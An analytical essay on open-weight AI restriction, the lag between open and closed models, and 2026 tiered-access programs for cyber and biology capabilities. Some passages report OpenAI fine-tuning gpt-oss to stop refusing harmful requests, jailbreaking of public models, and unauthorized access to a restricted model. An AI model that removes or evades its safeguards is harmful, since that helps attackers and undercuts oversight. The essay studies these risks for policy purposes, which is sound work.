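The officials who examined a general restriction found little present harm that it would have prevented. NTIA said so directly, and Newsom asked for rules based on empirical evidence. Advocates of restriction worried mostly about future models. That is a good reason to prepare early, but a politician who acts on it visibly burdens companies and universities for a benefit that voters may never see.

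Lack of evidence explains why governments did not restrict every capable model, but competition probably better explains why they created so few powers to restrict a dangerous one. American start-ups depended on Llama and lobbied against rules that might make Meta stop publishing it. Officials also worried that foreign users would turn to Chinese models if American ones disappeared, and this worry became much more concrete when DeepSeek published R1 a week after the diffusion rule. NTIA had accepted open weights in July 2024 because it lacked grounds to restrict them, but by July 2025 the White House wanted more models released with open weights.

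Enforcement was difficult partly because models could be published abroad. California or the European Union could order Meta not to publish a model, and Meta would have a great deal to lose by disobeying. Neither had much power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, whose published models anyone in California could download. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered services offered to the public in China and did not stop its companies from publishing weights abroad. NTIA had concluded that restrictions would depend largely on agreement between countries, but no such agreement existed.

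The governments' position changed in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's closed models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By July, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, both the American and Chinese governments had signaled that they planned to rein in open-weight models.

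## From preventing spread to buying time, 2024–2025

The proposals of 2023 called on developers and governments to prevent the spread of dangerous models. By 2025, many people who still favored restriction aimed only to give defenders time to prepare, because they expected open-weight models to match any restricted model eventually. The value of this strategy depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

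### Measuring the open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4 about 126. Epoch can then compare when closed and open-weight models first reached a given score.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the average lag for open-weight models since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its summary rounded this to "3 months". Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, so Epoch counted it as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months.

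In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous test. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

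Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, shows why the two tests differ. It scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on the outright comparison. But both scores have a margin of error of several points. If the two models are treated as equal, the lag is only the time since a clearly better model appeared.

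The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the methods differ and the first estimate's margin of error includes four months. Epoch also thought its figure might be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

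Other estimates range from about two months to more than a year. Epoch had reported in November 2024 that open models were about a year behind. According to TIME, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Yet on Epoch's later index it scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time of its release, so the lag was close to zero. Both findings can be right because closed models had improved fairly little on the index in those 16 months. GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 128 and Claude 130. When the leading models improve slowly, a difference of two or three points can represent a year of progress, and a statistical test may not detect it.

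Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, used its own suite of tests and judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, and found a lag of about two to 3.5 months by that June, down from nearly ten in December 2024. It measured the lag behind the oldest closed model with at least the same score. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

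A decision about restriction requires knowing the lag for a particular dangerous skill, which none of these averages gives. For cyberattacks, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, longer than the general average.

### What DeepSeek R1 changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a test of how well models solve unusual machine-learning problems, and found that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same test.

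Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) described in *Beyond the Binary* how OpenAI and Anthropic soon released much better closed models, but an updated R1 came close to them again within months. They also pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer therefore controls its own model but has little control over how soon open models catch up.

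R1 was also a problem for rules based on computing power. Epoch estimated that training it took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twenty-fifth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. A regulator who relied on either threshold would have missed R1, although it competed with the best closed models of a few months earlier.

Some arms control specialists took this as a reason to look beyond existing methods. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argued that cheap models on local hardware let a group seeking weapons of mass destruction avoid detection, refusals and oversight. It concluded that the verification and safeguards used for nuclear arms were no longer sufficient to govern these risks.

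R1's test scores probably exaggerated how far capabilities had spread. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks that customers paid Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but a model that does well on tests may still be of little use in a long, practical task, including an attack.

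### OpenAI and Meta reconsider

R1 also influenced OpenAI. On 31 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though not everyone at the company agreed and changing the strategy was not its highest priority. A free competitor had just attracted enormous attention, which was reason enough for OpenAI to want an open model of its own, so the statement doesn't show that the company had changed its mind about safety.

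Altman later postponed the model's release for more safety tests because OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the main test, which estimated how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It had access to a web browser while practising tasks relevant to creating a biological threat, and it practised hacking challenges in a programming environment.

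The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI did not think the difference was large enough for publication to substantially advance what was freely available. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

This was much closer to a real test of the decision than the GPT-2 studies had been, because OpenAI examined what others could turn the model into before releasing it. Seger and colleagues had asked for such a test in 2023. The test used only the training methods of 2025, though, and attackers can apply better ones to the same weights for years. It also covered only two fields out of many.

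OpenAI in effect kept its best model behind an API and published one roughly as capable as what it had been selling half a year earlier. On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scored about the same as o3-mini, released in January. GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss, scored nine points higher.

Meta became more cautious about openness while OpenAI was moving the other way. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg had argued that open source was the best path for AI. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but Özcan and colleagues noted that it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026, was available only through an API, according to Epoch's data. Llama 4 had done worse than people expected and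 Meta was spending heavily to catch up, so the company may have been as concerned with protecting its investment as with protecting the public.

### The largest developers find the danger first

Before R1 appeared, researchers had begun working out what to do about the lag. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown began with the observation that training a model to a given level costs less each year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer calculations.

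As the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, more people can afford to reach it, and everyone who keeps spending the same amount reaches a higher one. If the cost halves every year, a model that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in three years, which many more groups can afford. But a company that still spends $100 million will then get a model that would cost $800 million today.

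The companies that spend the most are therefore likely to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others will follow. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the leading companies had a particular responsibility to test their models and share what they found, and that governments would have to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

The argument depends on developers getting ahead mainly through money and computing power. A small laboratory that finds a much better algorithm could reach a dangerous capability first and publish it the same day, leaving no lag. R1 used relatively little computing power but followed o1-preview, so it fits the predicted order and shows that the interval can be short.

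### Adapting to models that have already spread

Heim also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) with Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 licensing proposal. The paper argued that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It called for societal adaptation as well, which it defined as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

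They divided such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. All three could apply to the telephone fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe had discussed, in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice. A law against cloning voices without consent would help avoid the fraud. A company could defend itself by requiring staff to call back on a known number before sending money. A bank could remedy the loss by freezing and reversing the transfer.

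Bernardi and colleagues offered adaptation as a complement to restriction. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, went further in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted states to track advanced chips, guard model weights and require safeguards to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious groups. Toner agreed that such groups existed, that advanced AI could help them, and that a single attack might be catastrophic, but she thought that keeping dangerous AI from them indefinitely was the wrong goal.

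She based this on a distinction between two kinds of target. A "frontier target" concerns the best current models, such as how close companies are to human-level AI. Only a few companies can build such models, so governments can watch them. A "fixed-capability target" concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. That ability may need a world-class computing cluster at first, but a couple of years later it will often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports that models on consumer hardware match the frontier even sooner, within a year.

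Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar comparison. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons had required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. States could enforce it at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas copying a model needs no comparable material.

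Many defenders of open models stopped there, but Toner thought they had not addressed the danger itself. She proposed treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. This buffer is similar to the preparation window but can start earlier, when people can clearly foresee a capability that no model yet has.

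For cyberattacks, the preparations might include training the operators of power and water systems, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, they might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner said she wasn't an expert in either field and meant these as a sketch. She believed the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models after tests could not rule out such help.

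A buffer gets longer if people forecast the capability earlier or if it spreads later. Toner therefore supported the existing practice in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She opposed permanent restrictions, and suspected that many advocates of "nonproliferation" wanted a delay of a year or two but gave the impression of wanting permanent control.

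### Giving defenders a head start

Toner did not settle who should have the new capability during the buffer. Defenders learn only that something is coming if the developer keeps its model entirely private, but selling the model to everyone gives it to attackers on the same day as defenders.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, addressed this problem in cybersecurity. It used the term "differential access" for giving defenders better access to AI than likely attackers get. The 2018 paper on malicious use had discussed a similar possibility, the sharing of hacking tools among trusted organizations.

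The report described three approaches. Under "promote access", which suits tools with little potential for harm, a developer tries to get as many defenders as possible to use them, perhaps by giving small organizations free credits. Under "manage access", the developer offers a riskier tool to defenders more readily than to others, and may check who they are and what they do. Under "deny by default", the developer refuses nearly everyone. Even then, the report recommended giving access to a few defenders whose work is especially valuable, because attackers might later get something similar.

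The shift to buying time changed the purpose of vetting in structured access. OpenAI had reviewed early GPT-3 customers mostly to judge whether they were likely to cause harm. Under differential access, a provider also works out who needs the tool most and looks for those people. The hardest to reach may be the most exposed. A bank has a security team that can apply on the first day, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may never hear of the program. Some defenders like that volunteer might be better off with an open-weight model that needs no application. Tiered programs put differential access into practice in 2026.

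### A test for the preparation window

These arguments suggest a simple test for software flaws. Restriction gives defenders enough time if the open-weight lag is longer than the time they need to do four things:

$$L > A + F + R + I$$

Here L is the open-weight lag for the capability in question, A is the time it takes to admit defenders, F the time they need to find the flaws, R the time to repair them, and I the time until users have installed the repairs. The following figures are invented to show how the test works:

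| Step | Web browser that updates itself | Hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Admit defenders | 1 month | 1 month |
| Find the flaws | 1 month | 2 months |
| Repair them | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Install the repairs | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Total | 3 months | 10 months |
| With a lag of 4 months | 1 month to spare | 6 months too late |
| With a lag of 12 months | 9 months to spare | 2 months to spare |

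With a lag of twelve months, the same program protects both the browser and the hospital. With a lag of four months, the browser is safe, but the hospital has to run unrepaired equipment for six months after attackers can download a suitable model. Admitting the defenders on the first day would save the hospital only one month, while installation alone takes five. A developer can speed up its approvals but can't make hospitals update faster, so at some point funding hospital technicians helps more than tightening controls on the model.

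On these figures, the browser needs less time than nearly all the estimates of the 2026 lag, while the hospital needs more than even CAISI's eight months. The disagreement between Epoch and CAISI would matter most for a system that needed five to seven months.

A delay shorter than the formula requires can still be useful, even if it doesn't protect everyone. Defenders can repair the first flaw while they look for the second. If the hospitals install their repairs at a steady rate over the last five months, a lag of eight months would leave 60% of them protected when an equivalent open-weight model appears.

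The lag in the formula starts when a developer first has the capability, which may be well before it sells the model. A company that tells defenders as soon as its own tests show the danger gives them more time than the public release dates suggest. But the window can end early if someone steals the weights or gets around the restricted model's safeguards. Repairs can also point attackers to flaws, and Epoch reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published repairs into working attacks before users received the repairs.

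The test is harder to apply to biology, because there may be nothing to repair. Since relatively few companies make synthetic DNA, they could start checking orders fairly quickly, but developing new vaccines and building factories can take years. A twelve-month lag would help with order checks but achieve little for vaccines and factories unless governments had started work on them before the capability appeared.

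### What the new case gave up and what it kept

People who adopted this reasoning had to concede that restriction can't permanently keep a given capability from determined attackers, as advocates of open models had long argued. They also had to accept that withholding a model helps only if defenders use the delay to fix flaws. Otherwise, the public loses the use of an open model and defenders are no better prepared. This makes the case for restriction easier to test than before, because outsiders can ask how many flaws defenders fixed and how many users installed the fixes.

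Proponents of buying time kept the argument that release can't be undone, at least for new capabilities. A developer that publishes its weights on the first day can't regain the head start it gives up. They also still needed controls on copying, since defenders can't have a tool before attackers if anyone can download it. The case for testing models before release became stronger, because a company that doesn't know what its model can do can't warn anybody.

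Keeping the weights private indefinitely became harder to defend. Once defenders have used the delay to prepare, or an equivalent open-weight model has appeared, the same reasoning favors publication unless the developer has another reason to refuse. Özcan and colleagues were more demanding. They wanted developers to open models only when there was credible evidence that they could manage the risks, which time alone doesn't provide. But while a developer waits for this evidence, a competitor may publish a similar model.

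Delaying access to a model can prevent attacks on software flaws, because an attacker who gets an equally good model after users have installed a repair can't use the repaired flaw. If nobody can or will fix a weakness, a delay only postpones the harm, but that still has some value. If attacks would cause ten million dollars of damage a month, a four-month delay reduces the total damage by forty million dollars, though honest users also lose four months of benefits.

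The objection is stronger when new capabilities keep arriving. If a more dangerous model appears every four months and hospitals need ten months to adapt to each, they will always be dealing with two or three at once. They might manage this with more staff, but not if each round takes longer than the last. Toner acknowledged that very fast progress could defeat her strategy, and that someone might suddenly find a way to make already widespread models much better at hacking. Her argument concerned people misusing AI. She was much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escaped human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

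## Access by tiers for cyber and biology capabilities, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic turned differential access into programs that outsiders could apply to join. Both companies kept their weights private, and their publicly sold models refused some kinds of security work. The companies relaxed those refusals for customers who could show who they were and what they did. At first they disagreed about how many people should get this access.

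### Trusted Access for Cyber

A request to find weaknesses in a piece of code may come from the code's owner or from someone who wants to attack the owner. The request is the same in both cases, so a strict filter blocks security professionals and a loose one helps criminals. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), OpenAI announced a way to use the customer's identity as extra evidence of intent.

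The pilot began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation. Programs called classifiers monitored everyone for signs of misuse. Verified users still weren't allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It wanted defenders to have its best models early because it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon.

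A passport check identifies a customer but doesn't reveal what they intend. It still makes it harder for someone to come back under a new name after OpenAI closes their account.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

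Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It publicly described a few flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found without revealing it now.

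There is a good argument for starting with large maintainers, because a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs it. The think tank IAPS had proposed differential access in 2025, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as an example.

Outside testers confirmed that the model was unusually capable. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute tested a newer version on two simulated multi-step attacks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed one of them in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

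### OpenAI's objection, and its own top tier

A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI expanded its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", an apparent criticism of Anthropic. Sam Altman also criticized Anthropic's approach early on. OpenAI wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time. Neowin contrasted OpenAI's thousands of developers with the few companies that had access to Mythos.

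OpenAI was more selective with its most permissive model. The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could analyze compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could use it. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 companies, mostly large banks and security firms, that had joined its wider program. Five were also Glasswing launch partners.

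OpenAI was therefore more open than Anthropic mainly in its lower tier, where many people could get fewer refusals from an ordinary model. It was also sharing a variant of a model it already sold, which is easier to release widely than a new and stronger one.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had by 7 May. The public version of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards and would decline to demonstrate an attack on a published flaw. Verified defenders could get such a demonstration for a test environment, and help with analyzing malware and checking repairs. GPT-5.5-Cyber went to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, who could use it for authorized simulated attacks. OpenAI still blocked attempts by verified defenders to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

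OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing to do security work than GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. The public model already had the skill, so anyone who jailbroke it could get much of what OpenAI gave to vetted customers. *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that recent tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a month of the Glasswing launch, OpenAI was selling the public a model with cyber abilities close to those of the one Anthropic withheld, and relying on safeguards to control it.

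A criminal could also steal a verified defender's account. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing. Yubico, which sells passkey hardware, reports in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI extended this rule to all individual members from 1 September and required a hardware-backed passkey. OpenAI also warned that customers who did not let it keep records of their use might get less access, because it could not check what they were doing.

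### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model to the public for the first time on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was the public version, and Claude Mythos 5 went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a risky cybersecurity or biology request, they sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, which could still answer it. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be rerouted too. A US export order interrupted access to both models later that month.

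In August Anthropic tried a different approach, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could run Mythos 5 on their own code through Claude Security, a scanning product. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

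This arrangement is more restrictive than an ordinary API because the customer controls neither the weights nor the prompt. It removes the easiest route to misuse, which is prompting the model to do something else. But its safety also depends on whose code the customer scans, because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's software.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened restrictions on Anthropic's weaker models for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new tiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Anthropic tested them.

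| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks and development of attack tools, as well as defensive work | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |
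| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Trials blocked | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Run without safeguards |
| Trials completed | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 67.6% |

Individuals must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies must give their registration number and confirm that they have certain security controls. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also show evidence such as professional certificates and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic requires members to let it keep data to look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. It prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every level. Non-members can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, look for flaws in software they own and fix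 known problems.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage challenges, with five attempts at each. Without membership, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the success rate was effectively the same as without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

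The results show that the safeguards distinguish sharply between tiers. The results are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a patient attacker who keeps rewording requests, and they don't measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block. The filters did nothing in this test to limit what the model could do for Red Team members, so protection at that tier depends mostly on choosing the right members and monitoring what they do.

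### What the defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found by late May, most of them by about 50 partners in their own and related software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

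The evidence about open-source software is better because outsiders checked some of the findings. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were serious, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

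Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance found 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports across 281 projects. Many of these reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches before its usual 90-day disclosure deadline.

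In October Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Its own scans had found another 5,500, and over 33,000 of the total were serious. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners' figure came from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. The survey consisted of 33 reports, and the organizations classified their findings differently. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released so far at more than 9,300, about 7% of the findings.

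A low overall repair rate can hide better progress on the most important flaws, since many minor ones can wait. Still, the figures suggest that Glasswing made finding flaws faster and shifted the delay to repairing them. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic had predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On that timeline, giving maintainers more people to write and check repairs might be more useful than giving more organizations a tool that finds flaws.

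Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. In August, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source maintainers. The credits pay for more AI assistance, which can help draft patches, but a tired volunteer still has to decide whether to accept them.

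### GPT-Rosalind and biology

OpenAI applied the same approach to biology on 16 April with GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that over 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, because AI models trained on it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

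According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only business customers in the United States could apply to use the model at first. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. The public received a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

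GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.4 on only 6 of 11 tasks in a public benchmark. In a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, it predicted how RNA sequences would behave. OpenAI compared the model's best of ten attempts with 57 earlier scores from human experts, and it ranked above the 95th percentile. Taking the best of ten favors the model, although a laboratory that can test ten candidates might reasonably work that way.

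OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide in September and later divided it into two tiers. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes both. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires a further review. Laboratories at American universities can apply separately, through the scientist in charge. Customers may use the model only for internal work and can't build it into products for outsiders.

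The cyber programs allow time for repairs, but the biology program doesn't, because a drug company's use of GPT-Rosalind makes people less vulnerable to a pathogen only if it leads to a vaccine or treatment. OpenAI has a Rosalind Biodefense program for public-health teams and trusted developers who work on detection, diagnosis and medical countermeasures, but has published no results comparable to Anthropic's patch counts.

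### Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and the change in positions

In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High" in its framework for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access through Daybreak, a security program it had launched in May. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, again starting with a small group of vetted customers.

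By then OpenAI was deciding centrally which defenders got its strongest tool first, roughly the practice it had criticized in April. This was only partly a reversal, since OpenAI had also said then that models trained specifically for security work would need more restrictive deployment. Its models had also improved a great deal, and weaker models are easier to share widely. Anthropic had meanwhile moved towards OpenAI's position by accepting applications from individuals, though only for its lowest tier.

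### Who got left out, and who got in

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners then, even after adding 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The new partners included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Axios reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

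A volunteer maintainer whom Anthropic did not select could apply for Mythos in October, six months after the launch partners got it. In the meantime, small defenders had Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's public models. By October, open-weight models were only six to seven months behind restricted models in cyberattacks, so defenders who had waited for the strongest model had little or no head start left.

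Access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were Glasswing launch partners and could use a model that many of their competitors couldn't. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so they vet companies they may compete with. Under the October rules, a security firm needs separate approval for each product or service it builds on the restricted models, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, much as Shevlane had proposed in 2022. The US government now helps review the top tier, but the companies decide the rest.

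Some people gained unauthorized access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. Unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic could shut off their access, but it could not take back anything they had learned.

The security company AISLE questioned how much restricting Mythos Preview helps. It gave small open models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and they reproduced part of Mythos Preview's analysis. If open models can already do this, releasing Mythos Preview adds less risk than Anthropic's examples suggest.

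However, the comparison leaves out much of the work. A large program may have millions of lines of code, and choosing the right few to show a model is most of the search. Recognizing a flaw is also easier than building a working attack on it, and Epoch found that Mythos had made a major advance in building attacks. An attacker might have a cheap model check every part of a program, but would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. A fairer test would give the small models the whole program and count both the real flaws and the false alarms they reported. Even so, AISLE's result was useful to maintainers outside Glasswing, who could check a suspicious piece of their own code with a free model.

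## Government control of who gets access, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the first members of their cyber programs themselves, but in June 2026 the US government began to take part in those choices. Shevlane had suggested in 2022 that a company could hand decisions about access to a neutral third party, or that a law could give that power to a regulator. Congress passed no law and nobody set up a neutral body. Officials instead gained some of the power through an export-control letter, a request to OpenAI, and an unpublished voluntary framework.

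| Date, 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on early government access to new models | Voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls, with criminal and civil penalties |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organizations for Mythos 5 | The same controls, with exceptions |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | A government request |
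| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | It may reimpose them |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None |
| 4 August | Officials show the framework to selected companies | Voluntary and unpublished |

### The June executive order

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called Trump about the order. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, officials had considered a 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days.

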